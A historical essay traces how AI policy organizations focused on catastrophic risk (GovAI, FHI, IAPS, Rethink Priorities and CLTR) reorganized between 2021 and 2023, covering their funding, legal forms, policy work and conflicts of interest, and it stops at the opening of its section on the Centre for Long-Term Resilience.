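# How the catastrophic-risk AI policy community reorganized, 2021–2023

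## The community before 2021 and the kinds of organization it used

The catastrophic-risk AI policy community is the loose set of people and organizations that work on policy to prevent very large harms from advanced AI. Around 2020 it consisted of a few university research centres, one non-profit that ran public campaigns, some staff inside AI companies, and the funder that paid for much of the rest. By the end of 2023 it had separate organizations for testing AI models, tracking trends in AI, polling the public, placing advisers in government and lobbying.

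Many of the community's members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many were also longtermists, who hold that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Sam Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed that only around 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects.

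Their main worry was transformative AI, which the funder Open Philanthropy defined as software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Open Philanthropy saw at least a 10% chance in 2016 that such systems would arrive by 2036. That is a high probability for an event of that size, but 2036 was a long way off for anyone hoping to pass a bill.

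### The groups and what they produced

The oldest group was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. It had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a final report by one of its first researchers. FHI tended to pick up neglected topics, show that research could make progress on them, and hand them on once other people took them seriously. AI governance followed this pattern. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a governance programme, wrote the field's first research agenda, and built GovAI, which became FHI's largest team.

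GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* shows what such a team did in a year. Nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators produced two major reports, 15 academic publications, a syllabus and five opinion pieces or blog posts. One of the reports proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away a substantial part of their profits if those profits ever made up an extremely large part of the world economy. Other papers reported on a survey of 2,000 Americans about AI, examined whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, and argued that women's suffrage makes democracies less likely to fight each other. The team also took on seven fellows at an acceptance rate of about 5%, which implies about 140 applicants. The report lists only one formal submission to a government body, a response to the European Commission's White Paper on AI.

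Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was closer to government. It began in 2012, with FHI's former administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as founding executive director, and it covered pandemics and environmental collapse as well as AI. CSER's *Four Month Report June September 2020* records nine peer-reviewed papers, four submissions of written evidence and two policy briefs. Its *Four Month Report October 2019* (2020) records six papers and six policy reports. Only some of this work concerned AI, including 2020 submissions and briefs on the EU's planned AI regulation and the risk that armed forces would buy AI systems too early.

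The Future of Life Institute was the most public of the groups. According to its own history, volunteers ran it in its early days. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* reports that it gave out $7 million in its first round of AI safety grants in 2015, and that in 2017 it sponsored a conference at Asilomar in California and released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons. It also drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of principles for AI governance. California's legislature endorsed them, according to the institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). This was an exception to the community's distance from legislators, although the endorsement did not regulate anyone. The institute's other work with governments in these years was mostly on weapons. Its *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* (2022) describes a consultation on AI and peace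 that it hosted in September 2020 under a UN programme on digital cooperation, and efforts to educate policymakers about lethal autonomous weapons.

OpenAI and DeepMind employed people who worked on the same questions, often on the same papers. OpenAI researchers led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how developers could make claims about their systems easier to check. Nine of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers or affiliates. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had eight authors, six of whom gave DeepMind as an affiliation. The windfall clause report's lead author worked at OpenAI. In 2020, then, the community was writing papers with employees of the firms whose models it would later want governments to oversee.

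Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, connected most of these groups. Most of the money it spent came from the foundation Good Ventures (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them in 2020. The list includes FHI, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI, as well as established Washington institutions such as the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff and some members of Congress. The community thus usually reached legislators through outside organizations, to teach them about AI rather than to ask for legislation.

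Much of this restraint was deliberate. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's AI governance grants, wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* around the end of 2020 that tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for instance by favouring developers in states with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty". By his arithmetic, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit is worth 40 units on average, but a further 20% chance of 100 units of harm cuts that to 20. A few months later, he reported in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that after hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he still found very little consensus on which goals were worth pursuing.

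### CSET, the earlier Washington model

One organization had already set up in Washington to serve officials. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year, $55 million grant for Georgetown University to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and security that would start with AI. Georgetown announced the center under the title *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

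Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) sets out the case for the grant. If AI research kept up its pace, demands for government action would become more frequent, and the details of that action could matter greatly in ways nobody could foresee. National security officials tended to equate technological superiority with security, but a lead over rivals does nothing to prevent accidents, and the race for it can make them more likely. Open Philanthropy wanted officials to hear this from people they already trusted.

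CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research organization, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI that Congress created in 2018. The founding team included a former senior CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former chief analytics officer from the Department of Homeland Security and a former Pentagon cyber planner. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy, by way of a research affiliation with GovAI. CSET planned to track AI developments in countries of interest to US policymakers, write reports and briefings that offered practical options, and train people for government jobs.

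CSET's research also impressed the more long-term part of the community. Muehlhauser counted its work on semiconductor supply chains among the research since 2015 that he found most informative. But a commenter on Clarke's overview remarked that very few people at CSET approached these issues from anything like a longtermist point of view. This was normal for the funder's grantees. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of its AI governance money had gone to people who were not longtermists and might never have heard of longtermism.

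Even with this grant, one of the risks Open Philanthropy listed was that CSET could do harm by drawing attention to AI and security and so prompting the government to intervene too early. It was reassured by its belief that CSET shared its caution. The largest investment in Washington before 2021 was meant to make officials better informed, and nobody was funding a push for a particular law.

### The organizational forms

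A university centre is a research unit whose host university employs the staff, holds the money and sets the hiring rules. FHI, CSER and CSET all took this form, which gives an unusual subject respectability and contact with researchers in other fields. It also encourages researchers to write academic papers. Sandberg recalls that in FHI's first years, researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with their surroundings. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough, for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because of this kind of friction. So the host institutions, as well as doubts about policy, probably contributed to the shortage of work for legislators in 2020.

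A think tank produces analysis and recommendations for decision-makers. The term describes this work and has no legal meaning. A think tank can be part of a university, as CSET is, or independent, as GovAI now is.

A spinout is a team that leaves its host organization and continues under its own name. On its first day it has no legal entity or bank account, so it cannot pay anyone. Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives donations on the project's behalf, employs its staff, signs its contracts and takes legal responsibility for its work. This lets the project start quickly, but it must follow the sponsor's rules, including limits on lobbying.

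Those limits come from US tax law. A 501(c)(3), named for its section of the tax code, is a charity that may lobby only within limits, and its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A 501(c)(4) is a non-profit that may lobby for its purposes without limit, but its donors get no deduction. A group that expects to write reports and brief officials will normally become a 501(c)(3). A group that mainly works to get bills through Congress needs to be a 501(c)(4), so it has to find donors who are willing to give without a deduction.

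In a secondment, an organization lends a member of staff to a government body for a fixed period. Several junior FHI researchers took secondments in the UK to advise on technology policy. Secondment lets a small community gain influence with few people, because one well-placed adviser may see drafts that outside groups never will.

### Research, advice and lobbying

Muehlhauser opened his article on grantmaking with a story from 1991 that shows how the three activities differ. As the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and colleagues did research for the task force, writing a report on who would control the Soviet arsenal. Shortly before publication, they presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. This was policy advice, which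 means giving information and recommendations to people in office.

After the meeting, Carter stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill, which became the Nunn-Lugar Act and paid for the dismantling of thousands of warheads. Lobbying is an attempt to influence specific legislation, and an outside expert helping to draft a bill is a borderline case. Carter's group would clearly have been lobbying if it had asked senators to vote for the bill or urged the public to demand those votes. Nunn recalled that he and Lugar themselves brought in the other senators and had a consensus within about three to four weeks.

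The line therefore depends more on the request than on the audience. A seminar for congressional staff is advice, even with members of Congress in the room, as long as nobody promotes a bill. Disclosure law complicates this, since it also counts some contacts with executive officials. Clarke's word "advocacy" is broader than either term, since it includes working out who should ask for a policy, whom they should ask and when. He listed it among CSET's main activities. GovAI's windfall clause report in 2020 was research, and its response to the European Commission that year was advice. Its annual report lists no campaign for or against a bill.

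### Main events, 2021 to 2023

- **January 2021:** Open Philanthropy recommends a further $8 million for CSET.
- **2021:** GovAI leaves Oxford and becomes an independent 501(c)(3).
- **2021:** The Centre for Long-Term Resilience publishes *Future Proof*, a report on the UK's resilience to extreme risks, with co-authors from FHI.
- **2021:** Open Philanthropy recruits for its Technology Policy Fellowship, for people considering careers in US policy.
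- **August 2021:** Open Philanthropy recommends another $38.9 million for CSET, which takes its total past $100 million.
- **2022–2023:** Epoch (trend data), ARC Evals and Apollo Research (tests of models), the AI Policy Institute (polls) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (research) start work.
- **November 2022:** The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a large donor to effective altruist causes, files for bankruptcy.
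- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month halt on training the most powerful AI systems.
- **June 2023:** *A summary of current work in AI governance* reports more agreement on policy goals than before.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **November 2023:** At the Bletchley Park summit 28 nations acknowledge that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, in the words of Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025).
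- **Late 2023:** Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy announces that it will not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff; FHI closes on 16 April 2024.

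## How GovAI left Oxford

GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021, after DeepMind, Google's AI company, offered GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, a senior job. Outside the university, the group could hire and raise money more freely, and it did more work for governments. But for about three years its president, Dafoe, worked for DeepMind, a company whose regulation GovAI studied.

### The offer from DeepMind

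GovAI grew out of a research group started at Yale in 2016 and a programme Dafoe set up at Oxford a year later. By 2021 most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, but Oxford still housed it and gave it official status.

According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, a 2021 post addressed to effective altruists, the university told the group that Dafoe could not hold a dual appointment. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on that appointment, so the centre could not continue in its existing form if Dafoe went to DeepMind, and the team decided to set up a non-profit. The post does not explain why the university refused.

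The team had already considered creating a non-profit to support longtermist work on AI governance, mainly because it would have a much lower administrative burden and could take on new kinds of activity. Most of the team's members were also outside Oxford, so it had less to lose by leaving. The DeepMind offer probably determined when the team made a move it already found attractive.

GovAI's researchers could perhaps have stayed at FHI as an ordinary team under a new leader, since FHI kept an AI governance team after the split. When GovAI relaunched on 28 October 2021, its acting director was Ben Garfinkel, who also headed that FHI team. Dafoe became president, advising the organization and working on some of its research. The core team had eight other members, according to GovAI's relaunch announcement, and they worked in the same Oxford building as FHI. GovAI stayed in the city for three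 and a half years after leaving the university.

### The Faculty's freeze on FHI

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and from 2020 the Faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring. Relations were already difficult. Sandberg recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. FHI staff jokingly used this amount of work as a unit, "the Oxford". In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the Faculty's history. Much of it remained unspent because the Faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later banned hiring.

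GovAI's announcement does not mention the freeze. The direct evidence connecting the freeze to GovAI's departure comes from Sandberg, who wrote in 2024 that GovAI had left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the Faculty's administration imposed. He was in a good position to know, but he warned that his history would be neither unbiased nor complete. A short closing statement by the Future of Humanity Institute confirms the freeze without linking it to GovAI. Both accounts come from FHI's side of the dispute, and neither explains why the Faculty acted as it did.

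GovAI's annual report for 2021 offers some indirect support. In it, Garfinkel wrote that leaving Oxford had given the group more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme design. The Faculty had frozen both hiring and fundraising. GovAI also had reason to keep any complaints out of a public announcement, since several people it wanted to bring along were FHI employees who needed the university's approval to take part.

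Most plausibly, the DeepMind job forced a decision in 2021 and the freeze made staying look worse. I give the freeze less weight than the job because the case for it rests largely on one insider's recollection three years later.

### Independence in two stages

GovAI was still not a legal entity after it left the university. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, agreed to be its temporary fiscal sponsor. Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several effective altruist projects and later dealt with the fallout from FTX's collapse, then took over that role. According to a GovAI governance page, the trustees of Effective Ventures had authority over GovAI during this period. GovAI also had its own advisory board and promised to follow the board's recommendations, though they were not binding.

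The second stage, separation from Effective Ventures, came in 2024. It was still under way in May, the date of the staff list in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records it as complete but gives no month, so GovAI became fully independent sometime between May and December 2024. Its own 501(c)(3) dates from then, not from the 2021 exit from Oxford. The US charity controls a non-profit UK subsidiary, and the advisory board became a formal board of directors.

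GovAI more than doubled its operations team in 2024, partly to take over tasks that Effective Ventures had handled before GovAI became independent. A sponsor was useful in 2021 because a core team of about ten people would have struggled to do this work while also hiring, raising money and publishing research.

Neither stage allowed GovAI to lobby without limit. It went from being a charity's project to being a charity.

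### Money, policy work and fellows

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 for its work over the following years. The donors were Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, two other funders and an anonymous non-profit. By 2023 it was spending $3.9 million a year, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors.

One early use of the new flexibility was a Policy Team, which GovAI announced in August 2022. Its three members were Markus Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Lennart Heim, and it was to work out what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. It started with three subjects:

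- **Compute governance:** whether governments could use control over computing hardware to monitor AI development, restrict access to dangerous capabilities or pick out high-risk systems for scrutiny.
- **Corporate governance:** how AI companies should manage risk, and how their boards could oversee management.
- **AI regulation:** which rules passed now would help with later and more powerful systems, and whether they should apply to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

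Some of the team's methods worked backward from a goal. For example, the team might start with an effective international treaty on AI and look for policies that would make one more likely. This was much closer to government than most of what GovAI had published in 2020, but it stopped short of campaigning. GovAI said the team would spend some time advising and advocating, but expected to "lean heavily on other actors" for that. This depended on other organizations being willing and able to take the team's recommendations to politicians.

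GovAI did more of the advising itself. In 2022 Anderljung went on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office. In 2023, as the UK prepared for the Bletchley Park summit, GovAI wrote memos for British officials, seconded staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and spoke at the summit. GovAI lists seven pieces of policy advice for the fifteen months to March 2024, compared with one formal submission in its report for 2020. Five were responses to official requests for evidence, one was a comment on US export controls for AI chips, and one was a written statement for a US Senate forum on AI and jobs. The list contains no campaign for or against a bill. It is hard to tell how much difference the advice made, because the main evidence on the memos and secondments is GovAI's own account.

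Research still made up most of GovAI's output. Its researchers wrote or contributed to more than 60 pieces of work in those fifteen months. In one project, they asked experts from companies, universities and civil society about 50 statements on what AI companies should do, and found high agreement on many safety measures. They shared the results with policymakers in the UK and the EU. In another report, they argued that for some very capable models in the near future, the risks of open release might outweigh the benefits.

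GovAI's research also led to a separate organization. The 2020 paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* led to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had a $15 million endowment to support research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and each other. That was about four times what GovAI raised for itself in 2021.

The fellowships grew fastest. GovAI's seasonal fellowship, which offers three months of supervised research to people new to AI governance, took 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The table adds figures from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

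| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Full-time staff at end of year | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Seasonal fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Fellowship applications | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

The staff figures include visiting researchers, and the team had 25 people in May 2024. The number of fellows for 2025 is uncertain, because the director's introduction to the same report gives 74. On either count, GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 200 that year, compared with about one in 20 in 2020.

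GovAI also lost experienced people to larger organizations. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up the independent GovAI, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to the president of the AI company Anthropic. Emma Bluemke, who had built up the fellowship from a cohort of four, also went to Anthropic. Heim left to lead work on technical governance at RAND, a large US research institute that advises government. He had joined GovAI as a fellow with little experience, and within about two years he was regularly advising policymakers. Such departures are partly a success for an organization that aims to supply talent to others, but the Policy Team lost one of its three original members within two years.

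### The conflict of interest

When GovAI announced in 2021 that Dafoe would stay on as co-leader, a commenter objected that having a DeepMind employee in that role would give GovAI a severe conflict of interest in anything it did, or avoided doing, about regulating AI companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind, and AI regulation can affect Alphabet's share price. The commenter also claimed that Alphabet was legally obliged to maximize its share price, but later withdrew this. The objection doesn't depend on that claim, since employees can have reasons to protect their employer whatever the law requires of the company.

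GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. Its policy work so far had been cautious, and had rarely taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation or praised particular companies. It had not yet settled its rules, but it wanted a board without a majority from any one of industry, policy or academia, and it expected people to withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest. For instance, an employee of an AI company would take no part in deciding whether GovAI should publish a ranking of how responsible AI companies were.

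This answered only part of the objection. Recusal works for specific decisions, such as whether to publish a ranking, but less well when a leader's general outlook affects which questions a group thinks are worth studying. The appeal to GovAI's past neutrality does not help much either, because a company that wants to avoid regulation might be happy with a research centre that rarely recommends any.

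The arrangement at the relaunch was somewhat better than the one GovAI had first announced. Garfinkel ran the organization, while Dafoe advised it and sat on its advisory board. Under the rules on GovAI's governance page, anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest had to withdraw from the decision, and anyone with a strong conflict also had to avoid giving opinions that might bias it. The page describes the advisory board as drawn from academia, philanthropy and the policy community, but does not mention industry, where Dafoe worked.

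GovAI also said that it did not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organizations and would refuse any donation that might compromise its independence. The commenter welcomed this but wanted a permanent ban on company money, since researchers who expect a company to fund them later may go easy on it now. GovAI kept the word "currently" in its statement. It had at first named the donor behind the anonymous 2021 donation, but removed the name after the same commenter asked about the organization. GovAI said the donor was a non-profit funded from outside the AI industry, but outsiders could not check this.

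The conflict created by Dafoe's job clearly did not keep GovAI from working on regulation. The Policy Team made it one of its main subjects, and several GovAI researchers helped write the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which argued for regulating the most capable models. But it is impossible to tell from GovAI's publications which projects nobody proposed, or whether a recommendation would have been tougher under a different president.

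Dafoe left in 2024, when the formal board replaced the advisory one, and no DeepMind employee has sat on the board since. GovAI still works closely with AI companies. In 2024 and 2025 it gave several of them feedback on their safety frameworks, which define unacceptable levels of risk and how the companies will stay below them. Its former fellows regularly take jobs at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A researcher who hopes to work for one of these companies next year has a milder version of Dafoe's conflict of interest, which recusal rules are unlikely to cover.

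### FHI's closure and GovAI today

FHI declined after it lost its largest team, because the freeze made it very hard to replace anyone. Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of lead researchers and a promising group of junior ones. The institute was much smaller by late 2023, when the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and it closed in April 2024. At the end of 2025 GovAI had 40 staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak.

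The comparison overstates the benefit of leaving, because interest in AI governance rose enormously after ChatGPT and GovAI would probably have attracted more money anywhere. Under the Faculty's freeze, though, it could not have used that money to hire. Oxford still works on AI governance through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose director, Robert Trager, was also GovAI's lead on international governance in 2024.

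GovAI left the city of Oxford in April 2025, when it moved to an office in King's Cross, London, to be nearer to policymakers and a larger pool of recruits. Its funding has changed less. In early 2024 it was about to secure a commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its costs for two years. It planned to hire a fundraiser that year to find a wider range of donors, and was still planning to a year later.

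GovAI's largest recent change is its turn towards the United States. As late as 2024, it spent comparatively little time with US policymakers. In October 2025 it started its first fellowship in Washington, and it planned to open an office there in 2026. Some of its new US research has little to do with catastrophic risk, such as a comparison of the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. GovAI also planned a policy course for congressional and executive staff in 2026. Another plan for that year was a three-month fellowship track for people with experience in areas such as communications and issue advocacy, who would work on projects other than traditional research.

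## How a Rethink Priorities team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

In late 2023, a research team at Rethink Priorities took a new name, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Unlike GovAI, which grew after it left its host, IAPS was still legally part of the charity that had set it up. By then the team had already begun to move from long studies of strategy to short papers and briefings for policymakers.

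### Rethink Priorities and its early AI research

Rethink Priorities is a US research charity that began in 2018 and mainly serves funders and organizations connected with effective altruism. It works on AI, animal welfare, global health and climate change. It chooses some of its research topics and takes others on commission, so a foundation can be both its donor and its client. When it announced a programme to support other groups, it reported that it had grown from the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff to nearly 50 in four years (Rethink Priorities, 2022).

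The exact start date of Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team is uncertain. Open Philanthropy supported Rethink Priorities in July 2021 and later recommended $2.7 million over two years to expand the charity's AI governance research. By 2022 some of that research was public, including Cottier's study of how large language models spread from their first developers to others.

Some of the early work tried to find out what the field should aim for. Muehlhauser had complained that people agreed little on this. Max Räuker and Michael Aird cited him in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), where they called limited strategic clarity a key bottleneck. In October and November 2022 they sent questions to 229 people they thought knew the field well, and 107 replied. They asked each person for a "theory of victory", meaning the main plan for humanity to get through the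 arrival of transformative AI with good long-term results. They also asked when such AI would arrive, how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, and how respondents would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals.

An intermediate goal was more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but broader than a single project. A comparable goal in global health would be to develop cheaper malaria vaccines. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey from Rethink Priorities, and a list like this is most useful to a funder choosing between kinds of work and less useful to an official drafting a rule.

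OpenAI released ChatGPT just after the survey period. In a comment on the survey, a co-author called it unfortunate that they had run it before the release. He was pleased that two training programmes had put the report on their reading lists.

### The change of direction in 2023

By June 2023 the team had 11 staff. Aird and Amanda El-Dakhakhni led it, and the other nine worked in four workstreams, most of which had only really started in the second quarter of that year.

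| Workstream | Staff | Work in mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | 2 | Whether Chinese developers could get advanced chips despite US export controls, by making or smuggling them; chip features that could restrict dangerous uses of AI |
| China | 1 | Prospects for safety agreements between countries and for unofficial talks between the US and China |
| Lab governance | 3 | Safety measures for AI companies, such as monitoring models after release and shutting them down safely |
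| US regulation | 3 | Advice to other groups that were in contact with US policymakers |

The lab governance researchers designed each recommendation in tiers. A company could adopt the cheap version at once, and would move to a more expensive and more reliable version if risks passed a certain threshold. The researchers planned to publish new recommendations every two to four weeks, starting in mid-August. A contractor was building a database of AI policies that the US government could adopt in the near or medium term, with notes on their likely effects and feasibility.

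The US regulation workstream's priority for the next three months was to advise contacts at think tanks, technical organizations and government institutions rather than try to persuade officials itself, because these contacts had the connections and mainstream credibility that the team lacked. GovAI's Policy Team had made a similar choice a year earlier, though the Rethink Priorities team hoped to deal directly with regulators later.

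Aird thought the team's priorities should change further. Governments and the public had become more excited and more worried about AI than people had expected. Major domestic policy now seemed more achievable, so he wanted the team to pay somewhat more attention to legislation and regulation, in addition to national security policy. He also wanted it to focus somewhat more on governments and less on companies. Events were making strategic research out of date faster, which favoured concrete work that decision-makers could use immediately. The team would split large projects into short ones, and each person would do one major thing at a time.

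He also wanted the team to spend somewhat more effort promoting particular proposals, which meant building a reputation and contacts outside its existing network. Most of its effort would still go into working out which proposals were best. He described most of the changes as small or moderate and thought the team might return to strategic questions once it had more expertise or if governments became less receptive.

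One manager wrote this list quickly, and his colleagues may have disagreed with parts of it. It is better evidence of what the team intended than of how its members spent their time, but the team's structure did change in the direction he described.

### A new name under the same charity

IAPS launched in the last months of 2023. Rethink Priorities still used the team's old name in an advertisement for a project founder, which had a deadline of 25 September. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes the work the institute had planned for 2024.

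IAPS started with three teams, on AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. Lab governance no longer had its own team, although IAPS continued to publish on AI companies. The regulation team asked how the US should set up an agency to regulate advanced AI, and how that agency could update its rules quickly while keeping them well informed. The team looked for lessons in other sectors, and IAPS published a study of the Federal Select Agent Program, under which the US government controls work with dangerous pathogens.

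The institute wrote some papers from its own research agendas and others in response to decision-makers' needs at the time. It did not publish all of this work. Unpublished briefings can be more candid and arrive sooner, but outsiders cannot judge their effect, as with GovAI's memos.

A separate name probably helped build the reputation Aird wanted. A congressional aide with a question about chip exports would have had little reason to call a charity that also studied animal welfare. But IAPS did not fully spin out. According to IAPS, Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor and ran its operations, and IAPS answered to Rethink Priorities' board. GovAI depended similarly on Effective Ventures at the time, but it had come from a different institution. IAPS began as Rethink Priorities' own team under a new name, with many of the same people.

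Its legal position seems to have changed little since. In 2025 Rethink Priorities still counted IAPS among the projects it supported. According to Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also made a grant to IAPS that year, with money from Jaan Tallinn, and named Rethink Priorities as the charity that would receive it. The grant was for $272,000, plus up to $300,000 in matching funds. IAPS therefore seems to have had its own public identity and leadership in 2025, but was not yet a separate charity.

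Open Philanthropy remained the largest known funder. In January 2024 it recommended $2,916,898 for IAPS's salaries and other running costs, and it later added $828,049. These grants and the earlier $2.7 million for AI governance research total about $6.5 million.

IAPS refuses money from for-profit organizations, and any other money it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. This rule was firmer than GovAI's, which applied only "currently". It protects IAPS from pressure by AI companies but does much less to reduce its reliance on one foundation, which had commissioned the Rethink Priorities team's best-known survey and then paid much of IAPS's costs.

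### Rethink Priorities as a host for other groups

Rethink Priorities also hosted groups that other people had started, through its Special Projects Program. The program began in July 2022, after the charity had found that it was good at hiring and administration. One of the first groups it supported was Epoch, which collects data on trends in AI. By November 2023 the program had five full-time staff. It sponsored seven projects that year, including Epoch, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, a fellowship in Cambridge on existential risk, and an institute on insect farming. IAPS was not among the seven, which fits its origin as an internal team.

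Under Rethink Priorities' arrangement, the founders kept control of decisions, while the charity provided financial oversight and shared its tax-exempt status. Besides handling grants, staff and contracts, as sponsors usually do, it could help with visas and organize events. It would coordinate and review grant applications but would not write them or speak to funders for a project, so founders still had to raise their own money.

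According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, fees for new projects typically start at 14% and vary with a project's needs and complexity. If the fee applies to the whole budget, a group that spends $1 million a year would pay about $140,000. That might be cheaper than hiring its own finance, legal and recruitment staff, especially in the first year. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said the sponsor had freed hundreds of hours and that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring rounds without it. He said this in a testimonial for Rethink Priorities, where praise is expected, but GovAI had to double its operations team when it left its own sponsor, which suggests that the savings were real.

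By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, about one for every 13. It had also brought 114 people into jobs at those projects, including 42 it had recruited itself. The supported projects had direct costs of $5.1 million in 2023, according to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, and Rethink Priorities forecast $6.45 million for 2024.

The arrangement carried risks for both sides. Rethink Priorities was legally responsible for work it did not direct. It required projects to follow the law and its own rules on harassment and conflicts of interest, partly to protect their shared non-profit status. A project that broke the limits on lobbying could therefore have harmed others that did no lobbying.

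A project could also lose its sponsor. Rethink Charity, another sponsor of effective altruist projects, decided to wind down its sponsorship programme in 2022 because others could offer services as good or better at a similar cost. It named Rethink Priorities and Effective Ventures' operations arm as alternatives. Effective Ventures then had to deal with the collapse of FTX, so a project that had moved there would have found its new sponsor in difficulty.

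Sponsorship also made the community's new organizations look more separate than they were. At the end of 2023, Epoch, Apollo Research and IAPS had different leaders and did different research, but one charity was legally responsible for all three.

Rethink Priorities sometimes went further and acted as an incubator, choosing an idea and then looking for someone to carry it out. In September 2022 it was especially interested in hosting longtermist "megaprojects", such as refuges to protect civilization. A year later it was looking for a founder for a project to steer university students towards careers in US AI policy. It offered seed funding for a pilot, a stipend of $4,500 to $6,500 a month, and an advisory committee that would govern the project until it became independent. Its researchers had started with hundreds of ideas for reducing existential risk. They were especially keen on this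 one because policymakers often lacked expertise in AI, and few programmes prepared students for jobs in Congress, federal agencies or Washington think tanks.

### IAPS's policy work since the launch

After 2023, IAPS did more to influence officials directly. By May 2025 it had published at least six responses to US government requests for comment, including ones to the agencies that set technical standards and enforce export controls. In October 2024 it hired Jenny Marron, who had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, as director of policy and engagement. She became executive director a year later, according to IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. By then Aird had left for the research institute RAND and later the funder Longview Philanthropy, though MATS's *Michael Aird* still lists him as an adviser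 to IAPS.

The institute's work also became more closely connected with particular bills. In its review of 2025, IAPS claimed that the Chip Security Act drew on its research on verifying the location of AI chips, and that the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act drew on its proposal for a whistleblower programme at the agency that enforces export controls. IAPS also saw its recommendations on chip location and research priorities in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

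These are the institute's own claims, and they don't show what would have happened without it. Legislators can also use published research without lobbying by the people who wrote it. Still, IAPS was working much closer to legislation than its predecessor had in 2022. In early 2026 it published a brief with its own recommendations on the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. As part of a charity, it could lobby for the bill only within limits.

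IAPS has also become a large source of trained people. In 2025 it chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants and hired ten staff. It published eight major reports that year, on subjects including AI agents, chip smuggling and data centre security. In January 2026 it returned to the question behind the 2022 survey with *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, which rates nine broad strategies by their feasibility and their effects on the main risks.

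## Advising the UK government: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, began with two former civil servants who took other people's research to the government. GovAI's Policy Team planned to leave this kind of work mostly to others. GovAI and IAPS both began with researchers, who gradually began working more closely with officials.

### Origins and method

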